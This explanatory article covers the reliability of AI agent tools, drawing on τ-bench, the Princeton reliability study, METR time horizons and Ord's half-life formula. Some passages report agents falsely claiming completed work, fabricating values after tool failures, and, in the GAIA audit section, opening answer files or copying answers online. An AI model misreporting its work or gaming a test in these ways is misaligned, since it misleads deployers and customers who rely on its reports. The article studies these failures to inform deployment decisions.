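# The reliability of AI agent tools as an economic and safety concern

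## What AI agent tools are and how they act

AI agent tools are software products built around an *agent*, an artificial intelligence (AI) model that works on a task over several steps by choosing actions and carrying them out with other software. People and companies use them to change program code, answer customers, move money and edit files. The model is nearly always a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT.

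### A booking change, step by step

When a customer asks in an airline's chat window to move a flight from Thursday to Friday, the software around the model first combines the airline's rules on changes and refunds, a description of each available tool, and the customer's message into one long text. This software is called the *scaffold*, though many developers call it the "harness". The model reads the text and produces either a reply to the customer or a *tool call*, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies the values to run it with, called arguments. In this example, the call names the tool that looks up a reservation, and its argument is the reservation number.

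The model only writes the call. The scaffold runs it, adds the result (passenger, flight, cabin, means of payment) to the text, and passes the longer text back to the model. The next call searches for Friday flights and returns a list. The model checks the options against the airline's rules and sends the customer the price difference with a request to confirm. The calls so far have only read data, but the next one changes it, replacing Thursday with Friday in the airline's reservation database. The agent then sends a message that the change is complete. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) summarizes this cycle as gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome.

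That database is in *production*, meaning it is part of the live systems and data the business depends on, rather than a test copy. Once the record changes, the airline can sell the Thursday seat to somebody else. The airline is the *deployer*, the business or person who puts an agent tool to work and decides what it may access. That decision matters because an agent can do only what its tools let it do. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) gives the example of ChatGPT, which can open a user's Google Drive only if the user has switched on a Drive tool, or has supplied a browser or code tool and the credentials to get in.

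The example resembles *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a well-known *benchmark*, which is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that lets researchers compare AI systems. It includes a mock airline with 500 users, 300 flights, 2,000 reservations and thirteen tools, six of which write to the database. A second language model plays the customer. The agent can word its replies freely, but a run succeeds only if the database ends up identical to the one correct end state and the replies contain the information the customer needed. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, similarly defines the outcome as whether a reservation exists in the database, not whether the agent says it has booked the flight. Anthropic adds that any such test measures the model and the scaffold together.

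Benchmarks have their own faults. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that τ-bench can give full marks to an agent that makes the right change without first asking the customer, even though the mock company's policy forbids this. The answer key can also be wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen models on the airline tasks but used only 26 of the original 50, because an earlier audit had found errors in the other 24. The airline is also simulated, so an agent's failures don't affect real passengers.

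### Why acting differs from answering

If a chatbot misstates an airline's fare rules, the customer can ignore the answer or look the rules up, and the mistake does harm only if somebody believes it and acts on it. That does happen. Rabanser and colleagues mention a New York City government chatbot that gave illegal business advice, though a person still had to act on the advice before it could do damage. When an agent changes the wrong flight booking, the record has already changed by the time anyone reads about it. Correcting the mistake takes another action, which may no longer be possible.

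In the retail half of τ-bench, a customer wanted to exchange a couple of items from a delivered order. The mock shop allows only one exchange per delivered order, so the agent had to include every item in a single call. The agent, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, submitted the first item by itself. The tool worked correctly and processed the call as specified, which used up the order's one exchange and left the customer unable to exchange the second item.

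Stein sorts agent tools into three types. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as by editing a file, sending an email or making a payment. An agent with only reasoning tools can mislead its user but cannot itself alter anything. Stein estimates from download counts that action tools grew from 27% of tool use in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. Action tools vary widely in how much they can alter. One might only send cryptocurrency, while another controls a computer's mouse and so can reach nearly everything that a person at the machine could. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), a catalogue of deployed products, includes only systems that can change their environment substantially, which in practice means having write access to a computer.

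### Assisting a person and acting alone

The harm an error does also depends on whether anyone checks the agent's output before it takes effect. An agent may assist a person who approves the output first, as when a programmer reads a proposed code change and accepts or rejects it. It may also act alone, with its output as the final action, as the airline's chat agent does, or a program that processes invoices overnight.

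Rabanser and colleagues distinguish augmentation, where a person reviews the agent's work, from automation, where the agent acts on its own, and they argue that the demands on an agent should rise with its autonomy. They say coding assistants have been widely adopted despite imperfect reliability because human reviewers catch many of the errors. In their view, an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable on its own. *New Paper*, a plain-language summary of the same work by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, says that reviewed tools get a reliability "discount", though the review takes people's time.

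Depending on its settings, the same coding agent can stop for permission at each step or run through a long series of actions from a single prompt. Stein points out that an agent's autonomy comes from this configuration, not from its tools. So nobody can judge whether a model is safe to use unattended without knowing what it can access and how it is configured.

People can also approve an agent's action without reviewing it. The airline customer confirmed the change to Friday but saw only the agent's messages, not the tool results or the airline's internal rules. Simulated customers in τ-bench gave similarly uninformed confirmations. One approved a replacement lamp on the agent's recommendation without checking its features. The customer in the exchange case approved sending one item, unaware that this would rule out the other. Yao and colleagues consider this realistic, since real customers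 don't know a company's policies either, and put the burden on the agent. An agent that relies on such confirmations is effectively acting without human review.

### Where errors enter

A mistake can come in at every turn of the cycle, and the places are much the same whether the agent books flights or edits code:

- The agent misreads the request: a customer wants to exchange a pair of shoes, and the agent arranges a return.
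- It picks the wrong tool: the airline does not allow changes to basic economy tickets, and the agent tries to change one when it should offer to cancel and rebook.
- It picks the right tool and fills in a wrong argument: the customer wants a dimmer lamp that runs off a wall adapter, and the agent enters the item number of a different lamp.
- It misreads the result: a tool returns a list of T-shirts, and the agent announces eleven available options when the list gives another number.
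- It reports completion falsely: the agent tells a customer that a $686 refund has gone to the customer's card, and the database holds no record of one.

The ticket and lamp examples draw on τ-bench. The T-shirt example comes from *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), and the missing refund from *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026). The list leaves out agents that stop too early. In τ-bench, one customer wanted a wrong address corrected in all orders, but the agent quit after checking one.

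Wrong arguments are the easiest of these mistakes to underrate, because people may expect ordinary software to reject them, but it rejects only those that somebody wrote a check for. Barke and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, reviewed 170 failed agent runs by hand and marked the first error in each from which the agent never recovered. That error was a malformed or incomplete tool call in only one run. Yet Yao and colleagues, examining 36 failures of a GPT-4o agent in the retail tasks, had traced 55% to a wrong argument or to wrong information given to the customer. These findings are compatible because a well-formed call can still specify the wrong item. The τ-bench airline software returns an error if the agent tries to charge a payment method that is not in the customer's profile. But it does not check the number of bags to charge for, which the agent must work out from the customer's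 membership tier and cabin class.

Misread results were far more common in the Microsoft collection. They were the decisive error in about a fifth of the failed retail runs and about a third of the failures in each of the other three groups, which included cloud-service incidents and open-ended web tasks. In another third of the retail failures, the agent lacked information it needed from the customer, so the request was at least part of the problem. The retail runs used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, so those proportions can't be assumed to hold for current models.

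Errors can come from the scaffold as well as the model. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) found that when a tool broke, the agent asserted a value it did not have or invented a reason for withholding one in 10 to 25% of cases, depending on the instructions. Nearly all of these cases involved tools whose responses did not flag the failure. Agents that received an explicit failure signal reported it honestly, and adding one sentence to the instructions cut dishonest replies by a factor of about ten. A deployer who sees only the final message would not see the scaffold's part in these errors and would blame the model.

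False reports of completion have persisted through several generations of models. Such reports made up 45% of the failures on airline tasks in the runs Advani collected, which came from models including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. Developers now track the problem. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), OpenAI's safety documentation for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours found in coding work, and Anthropic scores its Claude 5 models for false completion claims.

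### What agents can do in late 2026

The agents discussed here are capable systems. In 2024, the best agent that Yao and colleagues tested completed 35% of the airline tasks. The agents in Advani's collection, which uses a successor to the same benchmark, completed 78% of their airline runs.

The models released since then are stronger still. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, describes an agent that fills in online forms, updates customer records, organises a calendar, and installs and tests software by using the screen as a person would. On OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, it scored 72.6% with partial credit, taking roughly 40 minutes per task. Its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 65.7% and took nearly twice as long. Astra also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics, and helped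 prove a new result on how close together prime numbers can occur.

Performance varies more across kinds of work than the headline figures suggest. On AutomationBench, which OpenAI lists among its tests of professional work, GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4%, more than double its predecessor's 18.1% and well ahead of every rival in OpenAI's comparison. Yet the same model earned a nearly perfect score on a benchmark of very hard mathematics. Excellence at one kind of work is a poor guide to performance at another, and a deployer can't tell from an average score for either kind which jobs will go wrong or how badly.

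The model in the airline example is clearly capable of changing a booking. But the airline has thousands of customers and a live database, and nobody watches most of the conversations, so it also has to decide when such a tool is dependable enough to be given a task. Any person or company considering one faces the same question.

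## Reliability as a property separate from capability

An airline making that decision will probably look first at *capability*, which is how often an agent succeeds at a kind of task. Developers usually report it as accuracy, the percentage of test tasks an agent solves. But an airline that knows an agent completes 90% of booking changes still doesn't know whether the other 10% all involve one kind of request, such as group bookings, which it could send to its staff, or whether any request might go wrong. It also doesn't know whether a failure leaves the booking as it was or cancels it. These are questions about *reliability*, which is how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely an agent behaves, measured separately from how often it succeeds.

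The most detailed attempt to measure reliability in this sense is the Princeton University study by Rabanser and colleagues, whose final version appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. Its main finding is that agents became far more accurate over two years but only slightly more reliable.

### What engineers already mean by reliability

In engineering, reliability has long meant the probability that a system performs its intended function without failure, for a stated period and under stated conditions. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) points out that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) uses nearly the same definition for AI. Rabanser and colleagues think nobody can yet apply it to agents. The definition assumes a clear idea of what counts as failure, a known pattern of use and a fixed range of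 operating conditions. An agent can reach the right outcome by an unsafe route, which makes it unclear whether the agent has failed. It also encounters requests and web pages that nobody listed in advance, and the software around it keeps changing.

The team therefore reviewed what safety standards in aviation, nuclear power, car making, rail signalling and process control require engineers to check, and found four recurring concerns. *Consistency* means that a system behaves the same way under the same conditions. The US aviation regulator, for instance, requires flight-critical software to run deterministically. *Robustness* means that a system keeps working, or degrades gradually, when conditions change, so aircraft makers test sensors in extreme temperatures, turbulence and vibration. *Predictability* means that people, or the system itself, can tell when it is likely to fail. Nuclear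 engineers model thousands of possible failures for this purpose. *Safety*, as the study uses the term, refers narrowly to the harm that failures cause. Aviation's target, for example, is at most one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours.

Rabanser and colleagues present these four dimensions as a working method for measuring reliability, not a new definition of it. They leave out deliberate attacks, and they also exclude uptime and ease of repair, which they regard as properties of the infrastructure an agent runs on. They make the strong claim that all four dimensions are independent of raw capability, so an agent with modest abilities can be highly reliable within its range, and a very capable agent can be unreliable.

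### Two agents with the same accuracy

Suppose two agents attempt the same ten booking tasks many times. Agent A always succeeds on six of the tasks and always fails on the other four, while Agent B has an independent 60% chance of success on each attempt at any task. Both agents succeed in 60% of their runs, so they get the same accuracy score.

The Princeton measure of *outcome consistency* distinguishes Agent A from Agent B. Each task scores (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed, and the measure averages these scores over all tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Agent A therefore scores 1, and Agent B scores (1.2 − 1)², or 0.04, on every task. The formula comes from dividing the variance of pass-or-fail results, p(1 − p), by its maximum of 0.25 and subtracting the result from 1.

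An earlier preprint of the study got this calculation wrong. According to Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the study's online dashboard, the original formula overestimated the spread of the runs, so any task with mixed results scored zero. Four successes in five runs scored the same as an even split. The team corrected the mistake after several readers pointed it out, and four successes in five now score 0.36.

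Two other measures describe the same difference in terms of repeated attempts. *Pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and *pass^k* (read "pass hat k") is the chance that all k succeed. Researchers had long used pass@k to test code-writing models, and Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k with τ-bench. For agent B, the chance of five successes in a row is 0.6⁵, or about 8%, and the chance of at least one success in five is 1 − 0.4⁵, or about 99%. For agent A, both figures stay at 60%, because repeating a task doesn't change its result.

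| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Outcome consistency | 1 | 0.04 |
| pass^5 | 60% | about 8% |
| pass@5 | 60% | about 99% |

Which agent is more useful depends on the work. A programmer with a good set of automated tests can let agent B try five times and keep whichever version passes. An airline can't do this with bookings, because a wrong attempt changes the database. The airline would do better with agent A, provided it can recognise the four kinds of request that A gets wrong and send them elsewhere.

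Researchers estimate both measures from a limited number of runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs, the estimate of pass^k for that task is the number of ways to choose k of the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k of the n runs. With four successes in five runs, four of the ten possible groups of three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^3 is 40%. The estimate of pass@k is 1 minus the fraction of groups that contain only failures. Researchers then average over tasks. According to *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026), a single-attempt average gives typical performance, pass@k shows whether retries can rescue a task, and pass^k shows whether success is reproducible.

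Real agents fall between A and B. When Yao and colleagues ran GPT-4o on the retail tasks in 2024, it solved about 61% of tasks on a single attempt, but only about 25% on all eight attempts. An agent with a 61% chance on every task would succeed eight times in a row only 2% of the time. GPT-4o must therefore have solved some tasks nearly every time and many others only sometimes.

### How the Princeton team tested fifteen models

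Rabanser and colleagues used two benchmarks to test models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between March 2024 and May 2026. The first was 26 audited airline tasks from τ-bench. The second was GAIA, a set of 165 questions for a general assistant that require web browsing, reading files and running code. GAIA questions have short factual answers, and people typically get more than 90% of them right. The τ-bench agent works in a closed simulation with a fixed set of tools, while the GAIA agent searches the open web.

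Each agent attempted every task five times under the same conditions. Where possible, the team set the *temperature*, which controls how randomly a model picks the next piece of text, to zero. Runs can still differ at that setting because rounding varies slightly with how busy the servers are. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, don't let users change the temperature, so they ran on their default settings.

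Besides outcomes, the team compared the steps that an agent took. For one measure, they counted how often each type of action occurred in a run, averaged the Jensen–Shannon divergence (a standard distance between distributions) over pairs of runs, and subtracted it from 1. To compare the order of actions, they counted the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's sequence into another's, divided by the length of the longer sequence, averaged over pairs, and subtracted the result from 1. They scored the consistency of cost and effort as e^(−v), where v is the standard deviation of a resource such as money, time or tool calls divided by its mean, averaged over the resources. An agent whose costs have a standard deviation half as large as their mean scores 0.61. The overall consistency score weights outcomes, steps and resources equally.

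To measure robustness, the researchers changed one thing at a time and divided the agent's accuracy under the change by its normal accuracy, with a cap of 1. An agent that falls from 70% to 56% scores 0.8. They made three kinds of change:

- They reworded the instructions. GPT-4o wrote five versions of each task in the manner of hurried users, with typos, abbreviations and fragments such as "latest census pls".
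- They altered the format of the data and tools. Field names changed style, for example, and 14:00 became 2:00 PM.
- They made tools fail. Each call had a probability of 0.2 of triggering a fault, such as a timeout, a server error or a refusal because of too many requests.

The fault test was milder than that probability suggests. In the published pseudocode, the test software retries a failed call up to three times, with a 30%, then 50%, then 70% chance of recovery, before passing an error to the agent. The agent therefore receives an error in only about 2% of calls, and has roughly a one-in-five chance of receiving any in a run of ten calls.

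The team also scored predictability by recording how confident each agent was in its work, and safety by recording whether it broke rules.

### What the study found

Accuracy rose steadily over the 24 months of model releases, while overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on τ-bench and barely visible ones on GAIA. In late November 2026, Princeton University's dashboard still listed the same fifteen models, the newest being GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.5 Flash. On GAIA, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable. The dashboard has no results for GPT-6 Astra or its contemporaries.

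Outcome consistency ranged from 0.55 to 0.87 across the fifteen agents. These figures slightly overstate consistency, because five runs of a task understate, on average, how much an agent's results vary. An agent that succeeded half the time on every task would score about 0.2 on average instead of 0, and agent B would score about 0.23 instead of 0.04. Even so, the scores are well below 1, and Rabanser and colleagues conclude that agents that can solve a task often fail when they try it again.

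The agents chose similar actions from run to run but varied more in the order they took them. Scores for consistency in the mix of actions ranged from 0.77 to 0.90, and scores for their order from 0.58 to 0.78. A coding agent might read files, edit them and run tests every time, but start at a different point in each run. This does no harm if the result is right, though it makes the work harder to review. The amount of computing used also varied, especially on GAIA, where it could differ widely for the same question. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. The researchers suggest that larger models vary more because they can approach a problem in more ways.

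In the robustness tests, most agents coped well with broken tools and changed formats but less well with rewording. Scores for tool faults were often at or near 1, while those for rewording went as low as 0.76. The researchers call this counterintuitive because a server failure seems more serious than a typo. But the contrast may be partly due to how mild the fault test was, and the researchers say their changes cover only some of what happens to live systems. The results don't show that agents can handle a long outage or a redesigned database.

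Rewording also accounts for some of the difference between the benchmarks. In τ-bench, a garbled request to change a flight still points to the same few tool calls, and the simulated customer can correct a misunderstanding. On GAIA, an agent that reads a question slightly differently may start a different search and never return to the intended one. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that GAIA's looser structure may explain its flat reliability trend, and that the difficulty of the questions or the test procedure may also contribute.

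The GAIA results needed some correction before publication. The team audited its own software and found that agents could open a file containing the correct answers, could tell from file paths which benchmark they were taking, and in many cases went straight to copies of the answers online. The final version fixes these problems. The team also found that a missing software component had made the agents fail every task involving an Excel spreadsheet. Such a defect makes an agent look perfectly consistent, because the agent fails in the same way every time.

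The small number of τ-bench tasks is harder to fix. Milletarì and Kundu show that the uncertainty in a benchmark average comes partly from differences between tasks and partly from luck in individual runs, and that more runs reduce only the second part. By their formula, if an agent like A scores 60% on 26 tasks, its success rate on airline requests in general is uncertain by about 10 percentage points (one standard error), however many times it repeats the test. A trend across fifteen models is stronger evidence than a gap between two of them, but a difference of a few points on τ-bench means little.

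Other researchers have found the same inconsistency on other benchmarks. Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, had an agent running on GPT-5 attempt each of OSWorld's computer tasks ten times. It solved about 78% at least once and only about 36% every time. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), a Claude Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each and passed 24 at least once and 12 every time. Models also differ in how consistent they are. On a set of 50 tasks in the same work, scores varied between runs on 18% of the tasks for OpenAI's Sol model and on 46% for Sonnet.

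*DMAIC-Bench* (2026), which tests multi-stage data analysis with three attempts per task, offers limited evidence on GPT-6 Astra's consistency. On tasks where the right decision was to stop, Astra's pass^3 equalled its pass@3, so it never got one of these tasks right on one attempt and wrong on another. Claude Sonnet 5 was also fairly consistent on these tasks but less so on tasks where the right decision was to proceed, while GLM-5.3-Flash, a smaller Chinese model, showed the opposite pattern. Three attempts per task is a small sample, but the results suggest that consistency, like accuracy, depends on the kind of task.

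### Whether enough capability makes reliability redundant

An agent that succeeds every time is perfectly consistent and can truthfully claim complete confidence, so one could object that a sufficiently capable agent would be reliable anyway. In an appendix, Rabanser and colleagues accept this argument for perfect accuracy but reply that current agents are far from perfect on realistic tasks. They expect this to continue because researchers write harder benchmarks as agents improve. Two agents with equal but imperfect accuracy can still differ, as A and B do, when one fails on a fixed set of tasks that a deployer can identify and guard against and the other can fail on any task.

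The reply is correct but incomplete, because accuracy limits how inconsistent an agent can be. For an agent with accuracy a, outcome consistency can't fall below (2a − 1)², which is the score of an agent with the same chance of success on every task. That minimum is 0.04 at 60% accuracy, 0.36 at 80%, 0.81 at 95% and 0.96 at 99%. Outcome consistency therefore adds less information as accuracy approaches 100%.

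Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Life After Benchmark Saturation*, tested agents close to that limit on CORE-Bench, in which an agent must rerun the code behind a published scientific paper and reproduce one of its results. Five agents, all built on OpenAI models, passed 93% of their runs. As the objection predicts, the more accurate agents were also more consistent, both in their results and in how much text they processed, though this link is tentative with only five agents. But high accuracy did not make the agents predictable. Their average stated confidence was only 32%, and none of them could pick out its own failures better than by guessing.

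The Princeton scores show a similar split. Across the fifteen agents on the dashboard, accuracy and overall reliability have a correlation of about 0.9, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. That is hard to reconcile with the claim that reliability is independent of capability. Much of the correlation comes from the predictability score, which also has a correlation of about 0.9 with accuracy. Outcome consistency has a correlation of only about 0.4 with accuracy, partly because an agent can be consistently bad. The least accurate agent, which solved 17% of its tasks, scored 0.80 on outcome consistency, while an agent that solved half scored 0.55.

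So the two properties are distinct but not independent, and the objection gets stronger as accuracy rises. In their plain-language summary, Rabanser and colleagues say that high-stakes autonomous work would need 99.9% to 99.999% accuracy. An agent that handles 10,000 requests a day with 99% accuracy still fails 100 times a day. They doubt that agents based on language models are on course for the accuracy needed, and they expect each tenfold cut in failures to be about as hard as the one before. They concede that a straight line through their early results would reach full reliability within three years, but they think that is the wrong model. Their view of future progress is a forecast that their data can't settle.

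### What the scores depend on

Consistency isn't always desirable. A brainstorming tool that produces the same ideas every time would score perfectly on consistency but be useless, and an agent that always follows the same steps may get stuck where a more flexible one would find another way. Rabanser and colleagues raise this objection and answer that their scores only describe behaviour. Users still decide how much of each quality their application needs, and can reweight or drop a measure that conflicts with their purpose. Reweighting or dropping a consistency measure is reasonable for the order of an agent's steps, but less so for bookings and refunds, where two customers with the same request should get the same answer.

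An agent can also score high on outcome consistency by failing the same way every time. In *DMAIC-Bench*, 11 of 13 agents never got all three attempts right on any task that required a change of course, and their failures recurred across attempts. A deployer can at least plan around such failures. But outcome consistency means little without accuracy, and the Princeton team recommends reporting both.

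The overall score, a plain average of consistency, predictability and robustness, is harder to defend. The team leaves safety out because an average would hide rare disasters, but averaging also hides other differences between agents. Two agents on the dashboard both score 0.80 overall. One scores 0.55 for outcome consistency and 0.96 for coping with reworded instructions, while the other scores 0.69 and 0.80. An airline that wants the same answer for every customer would prefer the second, and a company whose customers write in fragments might prefer the first.

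A reviewer on PREreview, a site for open reviews of preprints, criticised the study's equal weights for this reason. The reviewer noted that a financial firm would care far more about harmful errors than about variable computing costs, yet the study gives no guidance on choosing weights. The reviewer also asked whether the measures overlap, in which case the average would count the same quality twice. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that their choices are subjective and advise readers to look at the individual measures. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) uses the Princeton measures but rejects a combined score and sets a separate minimum for each measure.

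The averaging also affects the headline finding. Robustness makes up a third of the overall reliability score, and nearly all the agents already score above 0.84 on it, so it has little room to rise. Accuracy on the dashboard ranges from 17% to 80%, but overall reliability ranges only from 0.69 to 0.87. A slower rise within such a narrow range doesn't by itself show that developers have neglected reliability. The separate measures are better evidence, especially the low outcome consistency, which other benchmarks confirm.

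The choice of scaffold also matters. The Princeton team used one scaffold for each benchmark and says that others could give quite different results. Nadgir and colleagues found that GPT-5.4, at the same reasoning setting, solved 95% of the CORE-Bench tasks in OpenAI's own Codex scaffold and 51% in an open-source one. Claude Opus 4.5 solved 82% in each of two scaffolds, but the outcomes differed on 12 of the 39 tasks. Some of that difference may be ordinary variation between runs. Still, a company that puts the same model in different software can't rely on scores like these.

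Rabanser and colleagues tested agents at temperature zero, which removes one source of randomness, and they warn that their results may overstate the reliability of agents that run at higher settings to gain accuracy. But removing randomness doesn't always make agents more consistent. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues removed it from three smaller models, using special software to eliminate even the server effects. The share of tasks that OpenCUA solved three times out of three rose from 12.5% to 18%, and UI-TARS also improved, but a Qwen model fell from 22% to 17%. All three remained inconsistent, so random word choice can't be the whole explanation. Small differences in what appears on a computer screen can also change what an agent does. When the researchers made purely cosmetic changes to the screen, the share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved three times out of three fell from 61%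 to 56%.

Vague instructions explain more of the inconsistency. When the same researchers rewrote the OSWorld tasks to spell out what counted as success, the share of tasks GPT-5 solved in all three attempts rose from 45% to 58%. An agent may interpret an ambiguous request differently from one attempt to the next, and each interpretation may be sensible. The researchers took their clarifications from the scoring software, so a real customer could hardly be as precise. But the result means that a deployer can make an agent more consistent without changing the model, by writing clearer instructions or having the agent ask for clarification before it acts.

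### Recovering from failures and keeping control

The Princeton framework measures an agent up to the point of failure and scores the harm, but it has no separate measure of what happens after the failure. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) adopts the framework's four dimensions and adds two for systems that act on the outside world or keep a memory. *Recoverability* is whether people or software can detect, stop, contain and reverse a failure. Engineers could measure it by the average time to detection, the average time to repair and the proportion of successful reversals. *Governability* is whether people can audit and constrain the system's decisions over time, which includes tracing where its information came from and deleting data when the law or a contract requires it.

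Suppose two airlines use the same agent, and it cancels the wrong reservation at each. One airline holds cancelled seats for an hour and alerts staff to unusual cancellations. The other puts the seats on sale immediately and learns of the error when the passenger reaches the airport. The Princeton consistency and robustness scores would be identical for both, because the difference lies in the airlines' systems. This is roughly why Rabanser and colleagues, who want to evaluate the model and its scaffold, leave out maintainability. Pan and colleagues evaluate the whole deployed system, including permissions and human oversight, which is closer to what an airline needs to know before it uses an agent.

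They also require anyone who claims that a system is reliable to define failure, specify the conditions of use, and supply evidence from the exact configuration in service. If the model, the instructions or a tool changes, the evidence may no longer hold, and someone has to retest the affected parts. Under these requirements, a public benchmark score can help a company choose an agent but can't show that the agent is reliable in the company's own systems.

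For recoverability and governability, though, Pan and colleagues offer questions to ask but don't score any actual agents. Their one new analysis of field data concerns self-driving cars. It counts 479 times that test vehicles in California dropped out of autonomous mode between December 2017 and November 2019, and divides by the miles driven because raw counts would have ranked the manufacturers differently. A company that deploys agents can't calculate a similar failure rate unless it records some measure of use, such as hours worked or tool calls made.

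## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent can change a booking in a few tool calls, but reconciling a month of invoices or moving a program to a new database can take hundreds, and the agent can go wrong at any of them. An error rate that an airline would barely notice when agents change bookings can therefore spoil most attempts at these longer tasks.

### The compounding formula

If an agent has probability e of making a fatal error at each step, it completes T steps with probability (1 − e)^T. An agent that gets 99% of its steps right therefore finishes a 10-step job about 90% of the time, but a 100-step job only about 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it finishes the 100-step job about 90% of the time. To finish that job 99% of the time, it would need to get about 99.99% of its steps right.

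The formula assumes that errors are independent, that the error rate stays constant, and that the agent never recovers from an error. Real work can break all three assumptions. An agent that misreads a discount rule may misprice every invoice the rule covers, so errors cluster in some runs and are absent from others. Some steps are harder than others, so the error rate can vary within a job. And an agent that tests its own code can find and fix mistakes.

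An agent's success on long tasks depends heavily on whether it can recover from errors. If an agent makes errors on 1% of steps but catches and repairs nine in ten, its rate of fatal errors falls to 0.1% per step, and its chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37% to 90%. Making a tenth as many errors, without repairing any, would have the same effect.

### How METR measures task length

The number of steps is an awkward measure of a task's length, because two agents can do the same job in very different numbers of tool calls. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the *50% time horizon*, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time. In a blog post with the same title, METR (2025) explained that length is a useful measure because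 agents seemed to have more trouble linking many actions together than with any single action.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how time horizons are measured. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of the tasks. It takes the geometric mean of the times of successful attempts as the task's length, which limits the influence of one very slow person. The agent then attempts each of more than a hundred tasks six times, and reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating. Finally, METR fits an S-shaped *logistic curve* that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of task length. The chance of success is 1/(1 + (t/T50)^b), where t is the task's length, T50 is the 50% horizon and b sets how steeply success falls. The 80% horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts an 80% chance of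 success.

A two-hour horizon refers to the difficulty of a task, measured by how long it takes people, though it is often misread as the time an agent can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. The people METR timed also came to each task fresh, like a new contractor, so an employee who knows the code would often need less time. Many short tasks don't add up to a long one. By METR's definition, a thousand one-hour mathematics problems are a one-hour task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could each solve one. The same applies to an agent that processes unrelated invoices all night. Its failures add up, but a mistake on one invoice needn't affect the next.

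Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The best agent they tested, running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a horizon of 59 minutes.

### Ord's half-life formula

Those results led Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, back to the compounding formula. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that METR's early data fit it fairly well if human working time takes the place of steps. Engineers who study how machines wear out call the chance of failing in the next moment, given survival so far, the *hazard rate*. If an agent's hazard rate is constant, its chance of completing a task of length t is

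S(t) = 2^(−t/T50).

The 50% horizon then works like the half-life of a radioactive material. An agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work has a 25% chance of completing two days' work. In general, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. That chance is the same whether an hour of work is counted as one task or as six ten-minute tasks in a row.

Setting S(t) equal to p and solving for t gives the horizon for any required success rate p, t = T50 × log₂(1/p). For 80%, the factor log₂(1/0.8) is 0.322, so the 80% horizon is about a third of the 50% horizon. For 99%, the factor is 0.0145, or about one seventieth. Each additional nine (99.9%, 99.99%) divides the horizon by about ten.

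| Required success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | If the 50% horizon is 2 h 17 min | If the 50% horizon is 40 h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | about 1/3 | 44 min | 13 h |
| 90% | about 1/7 | 21 min | 6 h |
| 99% | about 1/70 | 2 min | 35 min |
| 99.9% | about 1/700 | 12 s | 3.5 min |

The 80% row can be checked against measurements. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the formula gives an 80% horizon of 19 minutes, and Kwa and colleagues measured 15, which Ord considers within the margin of error. The fit is worse for GPT-5. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), on the forum LessWrong, lists its horizons as 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% and 25 minutes at 80%, while the formula gives 44 minutes at 80%. GPT-5 failed more often on fairly short tasks than a constant hazard rate would imply.

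Ord presents the formula as a rough regularity. It fits some agents better than METR's logistic curve and others worse, and Ord did not run a formal statistical comparison. Its advantage is that it has one adjustable number, while the logistic curve has two. Human results depart from the formula. People in METR's data succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard rate would then mean about 6% success on twelve-hour tasks, but they succeeded on more than 20%. This may be because people are better at correcting their earlier mistakes. But Ord points out that mixing strong and weak workers would produce the same slow decline, even if each worker had a constant hazard rate.

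### Evidence against a constant error rate

Mixing may also explain the GPT-5 result, because the tasks differ as much as workers do. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, close to GPT-5's horizon, METR found that the model succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of METR's six runs per task had an even chance of success, all six would end the same way on only about one task in 32.

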